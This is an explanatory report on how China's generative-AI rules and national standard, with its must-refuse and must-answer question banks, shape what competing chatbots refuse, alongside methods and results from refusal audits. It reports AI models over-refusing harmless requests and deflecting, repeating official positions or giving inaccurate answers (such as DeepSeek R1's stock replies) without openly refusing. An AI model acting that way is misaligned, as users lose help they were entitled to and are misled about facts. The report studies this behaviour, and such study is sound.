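# How National Content Rules Shape What Competing AI Models Refuse

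## What is a refusal, and when do the refusals of competing models converge?

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. The companies and institutes that develop these models also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making explosives or breaking into computer networks. Governments have begun to set their own requirements for what a model may output, and rival developers under the same government must all meet them. These shared requirements might lead rival models to refuse the same requests, and perhaps to share the same values. Testing either possibility requires clear definitions of what a refusal is and what it means for models to refuse alike.

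### One request, four replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain the history behind Taiwan's independence movement. A full answer might cover the movement's origins, its parties and the rival claims about the island's status. A *refusal* is a reply, or a block by the service, that openly declines to give what the user asked for. For example, the model might say it cannot discuss the subject. A *deflection* is a reply that withholds the help without saying so. The model might write about travel in Taiwan or suggest official publications instead. A *state-line answer* is a full reply that repeats a government's official position as fact, such as an explanation that Taiwan has always been part of China.

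All three ways of withholding an answer occur in practice. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered the Taiwan question by calling the island "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". Asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a deflection by the Chinese model Kimi, which was asked to help organise a lawful petition. Kimi gave a practical plan for a Canadian city, but when the same request named Chinese cities, it wrote about citizens' right to express opinions "in accordance with the law" and pointed to official channels.

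A count of open refusals can miss most of what a model restricts. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 restricts and that a panel of American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the other 97.3% with a stock reply favourable to China.

Some replies fit none of these forms neatly. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Such a falsehood may be a way of hiding the truth, or an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about the person. Pan and Xu count it as an inaccurate answer, separately from refusals.

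Silent omission is even harder to identify. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls it soft censorship and detects it by consensus. For example, if at least 80% of models mention that a politician is accused of a crime, the method counts leaving out the accusation as an omission. Because most models in the panel are Western, the method may overstate what non-Western models omit.

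In this report, a "refusal" is any case in which a model declines a prompt, whatever the reason. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses the word the same way and reserves "censorship" for refusals that stem from the political sensitivity of the content.

### Where a restriction can sit

A restriction can enter at four places between the raw text and the user's screen. The earliest is the training data. A model trained on almost no text about an event can provide little information about it, whether or not anyone intended the omission.

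In the next stage, post-training, the developer teaches the model how to respond and what to decline, using example answers and rewards for the replies that human raters prefer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that post-training changes the same parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that make up the trained model) that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable layer over a neutral core, as people often picture it.

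The company that runs the service can also place instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation. Users normally do not see them, but their wording can greatly affect how often a model refuses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested four alternative wordings on five models, using 36 biology research prompts. Refusal rates varied across wordings by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

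Finally, service filters are separate software that checks incoming prompts or outgoing replies. Lin notes that these filters can interrupt or overwrite a reply in DeepSeek's own app.

An ordinary user can rarely tell which of the four places a refusal came from. A reply that vanishes halfway through strongly suggests a filter, but a polite sentence of refusal could come from any of them. An auditor who sends prompts in bulk through the developer interface (API) can do somewhat better. Noels and colleagues sort refusals into error messages, canned texts repeated word for word across different questions, and refusals that the model seems to have composed itself. They attribute errors and canned texts to filters and composed refusals to post-training. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because some of the composed refusals came from models that did not know the politician they were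 asked about.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found both layers in one system. They sent DeepSeek's interface 646 prompts on topics that censors had suppressed in China. Four prompts returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned nothing. In another 72 cases, the model's written-out reasoning addressed the topic, but the final answer contained none of the prompt's key terms.

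Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a cleaner test. Running the model on a private machine removes the company's filters and instructions, so any remaining restriction must be in the model itself. Naseh and colleagues used this approach to show that R1's restrictions do not depend on DeepSeek's servers. To separate the effects of training data from those of post-training, an auditor must also compare the model with its version from before post-training, which is possible only if the developer has published that version. Lin calls the boundary between weights and filters in closed models "empirically opaque". When Weidener and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models 15 prompts that any cautious model should refuse, every refusal came back as a block by the service. Comparisons made through such interfaces therefore partly measure the services around the models.

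### Three kinds of content regulation

Content regulation means a state's binding rules, standards or contract terms on what a model may, must or must not output. How much it pressures a developer depends on what the developer stands to lose.

A licence to operate requires a service to get the state's clearance before the public can use it. China applies this requirement to services that can shape public opinion, which must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. A developer that fails cannot offer its service to the public at home. Because the same regulator reviews all the competing services, each developer has good reason to learn which answers pass.

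A general legal duty applies to everyone in the market, requires no prior approval, and carries penalties for a breach. The EU's AI Act contains such duties, and Noels and colleagues cite its requirement that developers of powerful general-purpose models assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Because this duty is so broad, each developer has to decide what to refuse, and two developers can comply in different ways.

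Government purchasing rules, such as those of the US federal government, bind only developers that want to sell to the government. A developer can forgo the contract or, where the terms allow, supply one version to the government and another to everyone else. Incentives alone suggest that licensing would make rivals' refusals converge most and purchasing rules least. But incentives don't show what actually happens, and a vague licence could leave developers more room to differ than a precise contract.

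### Convergence in rate, in target and in form

The *refusal rate* is the share of a set of prompts that a model refuses. Competing models *converge in rate* when they refuse a similar share of the same prompts. They *converge in target* when they refuse the same prompts, whatever their overall rates. They *converge in form* when they withhold help in the same way, whether by refusing, deflecting or giving the state's official line.

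Rates are the easiest to compare and the least informative. Take two firms that each refuse 30 prompts out of 100. A simple measure of whether they refuse the same ones is the overlap:

overlap = prompts that both firms refuse ÷ prompts that at least one firm refuses

Suppose two firms each refuse 30 of the same 100 prompts. If they share 27 refusals, together they refuse 30 + 30 − 27 = 33 different prompts, and the overlap is 27/33, or 0.82. If they chose their refusals independently, we would expect 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 shared refusals. Together they would then refuse 51 different prompts, and the overlap would be 9/51, or 0.18, even though each firm's refusal rate is still 30%.

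The overlap needs careful reading too, as two further cases show.

| Case | Firm A refuses | Firm B refuses | Both refuse | At least one refuses | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate, mostly the same prompts | 30 | 30 | 27 | 33 | 0.82 |
| Same rate, chance alone | 30 | 30 | 9 | 51 | 0.18 |
| Very high rate, chance alone | 90 | 90 | 81 | 99 | 0.82 |
| All of A's refusals are also B's | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

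An overlap of 0.82 signalled real agreement when both firms refused 30% of the prompts, but chance alone produces the same overlap when both refuse nearly everything. In general, two firms that each refuse a share *p* of the prompts at random will have an overlap of about *p*/(2 − *p*), and only the excess over that figure counts as agreement. In the last row, the overlap is low although firm B refuses every prompt that firm A refuses. Here it helps to also report the share of A's refusals that B repeats (100%) and the share of B's refusals that A repeats (25%).

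*FalseReject* (2025), a study of models that refuse harmless requests because they look harmful, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 refused, and that GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. These figures imply that both models refused roughly 56% of the prompts that at least one of them refused, and that GPT-4.5 refused about 15% more prompts than Claude did. Both companies are American and no common licence binds them, so competing models can agree considerably on what to refuse without one.

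Two models can withhold the same information in different forms. Suppose one firm's model refuses 30 prompts and a rival's answers the same 30 with the state's official line. Their refusals don't overlap, yet both models have withheld the same information. An auditor therefore has to compute the overlap twice, once for refusals and once for all replies that withhold an answer, and then calculate the share of common cases in which both models used the same form. Open refusals also vary in manner. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests outright far more often than other models, while Claude models tended to decline more softly and give some explanation.

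### How auditors count refusals

An audit sends the same prompts to several models and compares their replies. The simplest way to find refusals is to search for key phrases. Pan and Xu used Chinese expressions such as those for "sorry" and "I cannot", along with a 100-character limit on reply length. Their method agreed with human and model-based checks more than 90% of the time. But phrase lists become outdated as models change how they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while models from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. An auditor who still searched for "sorry" would mistake this change in wording for a sharp drop in refusals.

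Human coders can read for meaning, but they are slow, and audits now run to many thousands of replies. Most audits therefore use another language model as a judge and check a sample of its verdicts by hand. The judge often agrees with the human coders. In the study by Li and colleagues, they agreed in 95 of 100 cases on whether a model had complied.

In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that the paper's judging model had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer surrounded by long hedges. An error of that size could create or erase a difference between two developers' measured refusal rates, especially if one trains its models to hedge more.

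The measured refusal rate also depends on which replies count as refusals. Weidener and colleagues rated every reply on a scale from full compliance to direct refusal. Counting only direct refusals gives a rate of 29.1% across their 19 models. Including indirect refusals and replies without usable content raises it to 31.5%, and adding partial answers raises it to 47.3%. Auditors also disagree about blocks by the service. Liu and colleagues count them as refusals, whereas Li and colleagues, who encountered them in 2% of cases, exclude them from the analysis. The definition used here includes them because a user whose request is blocked has been openly turned away.

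The language of the prompt also changes the count. Liu and colleagues found that deflections made up 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese, but only 2% in English. An audit that counts only open refusals would therefore make these models look more forthcoming in Chinese than they are. Prompt language also affects models from other countries. Noels and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o refused more often when prompted in Chinese, and that two Russian models refused more often when prompted in Russian.

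The access route also affects which refusals an audit records. Most audits use the developer interface, and Pan and Xu warn that it may not show what users of an app experience. In manual tests, they found restrictions on single replies, whole conversations and accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, told users to change the topic and then erased the conversation. Google's Gemini refused far more often when Noels and colleagues ran it with its default filters on than with its adjustable filters off. The two runs used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

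### Refusing alike and valuing alike

To show that two models refuse alike, an auditor needs to give both the same prompts in the same language, through comparable access routes and at about the same date, and classify the responses by the same method. The auditor also needs to run each prompt more than once, because model outputs are partly random. If a model refuses each prompt half the time, the refusals in two independent runs of that model will have an overlap of only about 0.33. The overlap between rival models should therefore be compared with the overlap between repeated runs of each model.

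Similar refusals are not enough to show that a regulation caused the similarity, because some requests draw a refusal from almost every developer's models, whatever the local law. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them, largely because the requests were harmful in themselves. A study therefore needs a comparison group that the regulation doesn't cover. Measurements from before and after the rule took effect would be better still, because convergence is a change over time and a single audit can show only that models are alike when they are tested.

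Models that refuse the same requests may still have different values. A model's values, as the term is used here, show in the answers it does give, through which acts they treat as wrong, which policies they support and whose interests they put first. A service filter can add many refusals without changing these values. Two firms that installed the same filter would refuse the same requests even if their models gave different answers to everything else.

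A model can also question a rule and still refuse to help someone get around it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. The models refused or deflected in 75.4% of cases, but in more than half of those replies they discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Human reviewers thought the model that classified the replies had credited them with such discussion too readily, so the true share is probably lower, but the pattern is still clear.

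*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) looked for the same separation inside three open-weight models. In each, the internal direction that tracks the decision to refuse differed from the one that tracks moral judgement, though in the Chinese model Qwen the difference was small and depended on how the researchers scaled the data. According to the paper, refusal can still draw on some moral content even when the two directions differ.

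Two models that both decline to discuss Taiwan may have been trained towards opposite views of it, so a claim that rival models share values has to rest on questions that all of them answer. To test such a claim, an auditor would ask each model to make moral and political choices, using several wordings and turning service filters off where possible, and compare the positions they take. The comparison should include answers that repeat a government's line, because those answers take a position, while refusals and deflections mostly do not.

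## How do China's rules become a refusal policy?

A 2023 Chinese regulation bans broad kinds of content, and a national standard breaks them down into 31 risks. Chinese law does not list the questions that a chatbot must refuse. Each developer then writes its own test questions and trains its model to handle them. Developers make choices in doing this, so competing models could refuse similar questions or quite different ones under the same rules.

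### The 2023 Interim Measures

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, according to the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). They do not apply to companies or universities that develop models without offering them to that public.

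Article 4 contains the main content rules. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. They must not produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information".

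Parts of this list are fairly easy to apply. A chatbot that writes a leaflet calling for an uprising has plainly broken the rule on subversion. The rule against harming the nation's image is much harder to apply. An accurate account of a famine or a corruption scandal might break it, and because the Measures neither define such harm nor exempt true statements, the developer has to guess how an official would read the answer.

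Two further articles make a wrong guess more serious for the provider. Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as a producer of online content, so a company cannot treat a chatbot's answer as somebody else's speech. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. One illegal answer can therefore lead to a new block in the service filter and a change in post-training.

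Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The April 2023 draft was harsher. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains that the final version dropped the draft's own fines and its power to terminate a service, and made correction the preferred first step.

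None of the Measures' 24 articles requires a service to answer a particular question. Article 13 requires stable service and Article 4 calls for accurate output, but a chatbot can satisfy both while refusing to discuss politics at all.

### Assessment and filing

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. That description is broad enough to include most general-purpose chatbots. In practice, a company files its algorithm with the national CAC and its generative AI service through the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

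The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, 133 of them in the previous two months.

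The same notice lists another 955 apps and functions that call a filed model instead of running their own. These need only a registration with the local CAC office, and they must display the name and number of the filed service or registration they rely on. Such an app inherits whatever refusals the model's developer has trained into the model, so two competing apps that use the same model may refuse the same questions.

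Foreign companies that want to reach the Chinese public also have good reason to file, because Article 20 allows the authorities to block services from abroad that break the rules. Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI service, has completed filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### From 31 risks to the question banks

The Measures do not explain what a security assessment should contain. TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity standards, explained this in a document numbered TC260-003 in February 2024. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* described the document as the only detailed official guide to the assessment, though not legally enforceable. The document also barred companies from building public services on other developers' unregistered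 models, which left apps with fewer models to share.

Its successor is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

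- Eight concern violations of core socialist values. They largely repeat Article 4, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or region.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as the disclosure of trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information.

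Developers then build four collections around these risks. The first is a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The second is a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The third, a must-refuse bank, holds at least 500 questions that the model has to decline. The fourth, a must-answer bank, holds at least 500 questions that it must not decline. The must-answer questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

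The standard sets minimum numbers for each risk or subject. For example, the must-refuse bank needs at least 20 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which makes 340. The developer can distribute the remaining 160 as it likes. The same calculation for all four collections gives these figures:

| Collection | Minimum size | Tied to a particular risk or subject | Left to the developer | Updates |
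|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | Weekly |
| Content test bank | 2,000 | 1,130 | 870 | Monthly |
| Must-refuse bank | 500 | 340 | 160 | Monthly |
| Must-answer bank | 500 | 260 | 240 | Monthly |

The developer also chooses the wording of every question, including those tied to a particular risk, so two companies could follow the standard exactly without sharing a single question.

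These collections are used in different parts of the system. For post-training, the standard suggests that developers use their test questions to improve the model and then test it again, and it calls for safety training examples that human reviewers have individually approved. Keywords are mainly used to filter training data and check what users type. If a user repeatedly enters forbidden content, the provider has to suspend service to that user, which may explain some of the account restrictions that Pan and Xu encountered. The standard also excludes any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", so a model may lack some knowledge even before refusal training.

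### The pass mark

The main text of the standard states the refusal rule briefly. A service must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". An appendix turns this into a test. The tester draws at least 300 questions at random from the must-refuse bank and at least 300 from the must-answer bank. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second:

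300 × 0.95 = 285 refusals or more

300 × 0.05 = 15 refusals or fewer

To pass both samples, a model has to tell must-refuse questions from must-answer questions, even when they concern the same subject. Refusing everything would earn a perfect score on the must-refuse sample but exceed the refusal limit on the must-answer sample by 285 questions, while answering everything would fail the must-refuse sample.

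A careful developer will aim for better than 95%, because the samples are random. Suppose a model independently makes the wrong choice on 5% of the questions in each bank. It will make 15 errors on average in a sample of 300 and stay within the limit only about 57% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing each test, it needs an error rate of about one in 30, which means refusing nearly 97% of the must-refuse bank and only about 3% of the must-answer bank.

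A separate test checks the content of the answers. The tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions from the content test bank, and at least 90% of the replies must be free of all 31 risks. This pass mark applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it. A developer whose model produces forbidden content in a quarter of its replies therefore has to change the model itself, through its training data or post-training, because adding a service filter wouldn't affect the result.

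The standard refers to "the model's refusal behavior" but does not say whether a block by the service counts as a refusal. If such blocks don't count, a company could pass the 5% limit with a model that seldom refuses, then put a strict keyword filter in front of it, and users would see far more refusals than the test recorded.

### Why silence can fail

The must-answer bank changes the incentives on political subjects. Take a question about how China's national legislature is chosen. It concerns the political system, so a developer might well put it in the must-answer bank. The model could reply in four ways:

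| Reply | Does it count towards the 15 refusals allowed? | Could it break the content rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer that includes criticism of the system | No | Yes, for example by harming the national image |
| Refusal | Yes | No |
| Deflection | Unclear, because the standard does not define a refusal | Unlikely |
| State-line answer | No | Unlikely |

Repeating the official position is the safest choice in this table, because it uses up none of the 15 refusals and an official is unlikely to object to it. The standard does not require models to do this, and a plain factual answer would often pass too, such as one giving the length of the Yangtze. The pressure to repeat the official position is strongest where it differs from the factual record, as it does for parts of China's modern history.

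The standard's accuracy requirement adds to this pressure. Developers have to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". In a country with a censored press, the mainstream perception of a political event may be close to the government's account.

DeepSeek's R1 fits this pattern because it rarely refuses openly and often gives stock replies favourable to China. R1 came out in January 2025, before the national standard took effect, but TC260-003 was already in use, and CSET's translation of it includes a refusal question bank. This does not prove that the test caused the behaviour, since the replies could also come from official text in R1's training data.

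The pass mark probably makes companies' models more alike in how they refuse than in how often they refuse. It discourages every company from openly refusing questions on the listed subjects, so their models should tend to withhold criticism in other ways. Each question bank has its own fixed pass mark, but ordinary users don't ask questions in the same proportions as the banks, so two models with identical test results could still have quite different refusal rates in an audit.

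### One standard, many question banks

Several features of the system push rival companies towards similar refusals. They work from the same list of 31 risks, face the same pass marks and file with the same regulator. Some also helped write the standard, whose preface names 41 drafting organisations, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response centre. Drafting it gave these companies a chance to hear how officials and competitors understood terms such as "harming the national image".

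The list of names does not show who wrote which passage, or whether the companies ever compared test questions. Some major competitors do not appear under their own names, including ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI, which make the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao and Kimi. If drafting together made companies' refusal policies more alike, an audit should find that the drafters' models resemble one another more than they resemble models from these three.

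The private question banks, however, can lead models to refuse different things, because the standard fixes the subject of many questions but not which requests within a subject a model should refuse. Suppose two developers each write 20 questions about social stability. One may treat any question about a strike as an attempt to cause unrest, while the other refuses only requests to organise one. Both models can pass at 95%, because each company has tested its model against its own understanding of the rule, but only the second model will explain how a well-known strike began.

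Specialised models can differ even more. The developer of a specialised model may leave irrelevant subjects out of the must-answer bank, but must then add them to the must-refuse bank. The same standard may therefore require a general chatbot to answer a question about Chinese history and a chatbot for engineers to refuse it.

The standard's legal status formally gives developers more discretion. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as the website Tech Jacks Solutions notes, while the standard for labelling AI-generated content is mandatory. The risk list and the test methods are in appendices marked "for reference". The 90% threshold for content is in the main text, but the 95% and 5% thresholds for refusals are only in the appendix. TC260-003 had placed the keyword library and question banks in its main text, under "Other Requirements", so their formal status has weakened.

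In practice, developers may have less freedom than this suggests. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration and testing. A company could try to satisfy the regulator by another method, but it would have to explain why that method was good enough. Writing about TC260-003, Geopolitechs similarly argued that Chinese companies widely follow technical documents that regulators favour, even when the documents have no legal force. Developers can also prepare more easily for a refusal test with published numbers than for a conversation with an official about socialist values.

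The standard will therefore probably lead rival companies to agree on clear cases, such as calls to overthrow the government, and on which broad subjects need special care. It gives them much less reason to agree on borderline questions. Provincial filing could widen their differences, because companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang deal with different offices first.

### How the regulator enforces the rules

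Officials can check a company's models themselves instead of relying on its test results. Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain the sources and labelling of their training data, and give technical help. The national standard also lists government departments and outside evaluators among its intended users, so they can apply the same tests.

Much of the visible enforcement comes through "Clear and Bright" (*Qinglang*), the CAC's long-running series of campaigns to clean up the internet. A 2025 campaign targeted the misuse of AI. In its *China TMT* bulletin for November and December of that year, the law firm Bird & Bird described enforcement on AI and online platforms as "significantly intensified".

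A further campaign began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted problems including companies' failure to file their models, weak filtering and the deliberate contamination of training data. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which carries the regulator's account, authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and software agents, and removed over six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets.

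Provincial offices used different methods. The Guangdong office combined technical patrols with manual checks, site visits and formal summonses. The Zhejiang office examined how well companies' models screened content and whether their training text was safe. It then had companies improve how well their systems interpreted meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a change has not brought back an old fault.

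The companies' responses also varied. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known illegal content. Zhipu built a model to review text and images, with extra checks for users whose apparent purpose changes during a conversation. MiniMax blocked requests for viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek added checks for manipulated training data. The CAC gives only one example for each company, so the companies may have taken some of the same steps. Still, the examples involve different layers of the system and different harms, and do not suggest that the CAC imposed one technical solution on everyone.

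The second phase, which the regulator described in September 2026, focused on false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot were checking their source text and strictly limiting forbidden output. It lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for AI products whose operators refused to correct violations. Fines therefore remain available, even though the final Interim Measures dropped their own.

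These reports give an incomplete picture of political enforcement. The second-phase report describes seven groups of cases, and most concern people who used AI to make fake disaster footage, imitate celebrities or produce disturbing videos for children. The one group about AI products involves sexual content and other material harmful to minors. No case involves a chatbot that gave a forbidden answer about Chinese politics. Companies may avoid such answers so thoroughly that few cases arise, or officials may handle those cases privately.

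China is still adding rules. Measures on human-like AI companions took effect in July 2026, according to 植德律师事务所's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), and the October count of filings already includes one such service. On 3 November 2026, China's planning agency said it would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China had no single national AI law at that point.

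The planned legislation could tighten or loosen the pressure on developers. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that officials want safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and more disclosure of risks and incidents. They also promise transition periods, regulatory sandboxes (supervised spaces for testing new products) and a lighter compliance burden. The announcement does not mention which questions a model should refuse. A future law could make the present tests mandatory or leave them as they are.

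### The argument from one-sided penalties

Many people expect rules like these to make companies refuse too much, because a forbidden answer may bring a penalty but an unnecessary refusal brings none. When the rules are also vague, a company can't be sure which answers are forbidden, so it refuses anything doubtful.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Let *b* be the benefit to the company of answering a question, *F* the cost of a penalty, and *p* the company's estimate of the chance that its answer will lead to one. The company does better to refuse when

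*p* × *F* > *b*, or *p* > *b*/*F*

If a company gains 1 from answering a question and loses 1,000 if it is penalized for the answer, it should refuse whenever it sees more than a 0.1% chance of a penalty. By that standard, it would refuse almost every question about Chinese politics.

The must-answer bank adds a cost, *r*, to refusing. The company should now refuse only when *p* is greater than (*b* + *r*)/*F*. If *r* is 9, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%.

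This change also affects how closely rivals agree. If one company estimates a question's risk at 0.5% and its competitor estimates it at 2%, both refuse at a threshold of 0.1%, but only the competitor refuses at a threshold of 1%. Severe one-sided penalties can therefore lead companies to refuse the same questions even when they read the rules differently, because everyone avoids the whole doubtful area. If companies are also penalized for excessive refusal, their different readings can lead them to refuse different questions.

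A model can also repeat the government's position instead of refusing or taking a risk, an option the simple argument leaves out. This carries very little risk and still gives the user something to read. A company has good reason to choose it where the government's position is well known. Refusal and deflection make more sense where no approved answer exists yet, as with a breaking scandal or a rumour about a living leader. Counting refusals will therefore miss much of the caution that one-sided penalties encourage.

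The must-answer bank may not fully correct the problem. The company writes the bank itself and can fill much of it with easy questions about festivals and rivers. If a question about a sensitive event is in neither bank, the company's model can refuse it without affecting the test result. The 2026 campaign reports describe many penalties for bad output but none for unnecessary refusals.

The size of the penalty is uncertain too. The Measures favour correction before suspension, and the government has strong economic reasons to keep its leading AI companies in business. A large developer may expect a private warning for a first mistake, while a small one may fear that removal from app stores would force it to close. The two could follow the same rule with very different levels of caution.

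Competition for users discourages excessive refusal. A chatbot that keeps changing the subject annoys its users, who in China can choose among hundreds of others. Strict compliance also takes time that a company could spend on its next model. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry.

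Commercial pressure is probably weakest on the most sensitive subjects. A user who gets a refusal about Tiananmen gains nothing by switching if every domestic rival also refuses, and no company wants to be the first to risk the consequences of answering. On milder subjects, such as local government services or labour law, one company may find an answer that satisfies both users and officials. Its rivals can then see that answer in the app and train their own models to give a similar one.

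## Do competing Chinese developers refuse the same questions?

Models from competing Chinese developers refuse very different shares of the same political questions, although they agree in refusing a few, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. They look more alike when auditors count deflections and answers that repeat the state's position as well as refusals. The main evidence comes from a comparison of nine models from 2023 and 2025, a week of tests on five chat services in March 2025, and two audits from autumn 2026.

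### Nine models and 145 questions

In a 2026 PNAS Nexus study, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. The questions cover protests, dissidents, Taiwan, ethnic minorities and some milder subjects.

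In each of 100 conversations, a model received all 145 questions in random order, which makes 14,500 replies for a full run. Ernie Bot is the exception, because Pan and Xu could not always obtain 100 conversations with it. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Date | Refusal rate | Completely inaccurate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
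| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% |

The non-Chinese models are OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Pan and Xu left the Llama models out of the accuracy test because they sometimes answered Chinese-language questions in English. All nine models are now several generations old.

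The refusal count includes replies such as "I do not know", so it may include some cases where the model did not know the answer. This could inflate the refusal rates of the smaller models of 2023, but it is unlikely to explain a rate of 60%.

Pan and Xu call a reply completely inaccurate if it lacks the key parts of the correct answer. In a reply about Gao Yu, those parts are that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. Their automatic scoring matched human judgments 83% of the time.

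BaiChuan's error rate is low partly because it answered so few questions. If the percentages cover all replies, including refusals, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely wrong (8.3 ÷ 39.8). The same calculation gives 34% for DeepSeek and 9% for ChatGLM, which is within the range of the non-Chinese models.

Many of the inaccurate replies withheld information without openly refusing. One Chinese model, when asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that everyone should obey the law. Another, when asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals from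 the comparison.

### Could something other than regulation explain the gap?

The Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from censored Chinese text. If that were the whole explanation, most of the difference should disappear when users ask in English. Pan and Xu found that language made much less difference than the model's country of origin, though every model they compared in both languages refused more in Chinese. They did not test Ernie Bot in English. This evidence against the explanation is not conclusive, because a model can carry what it learned from text in one language into its answers in another.

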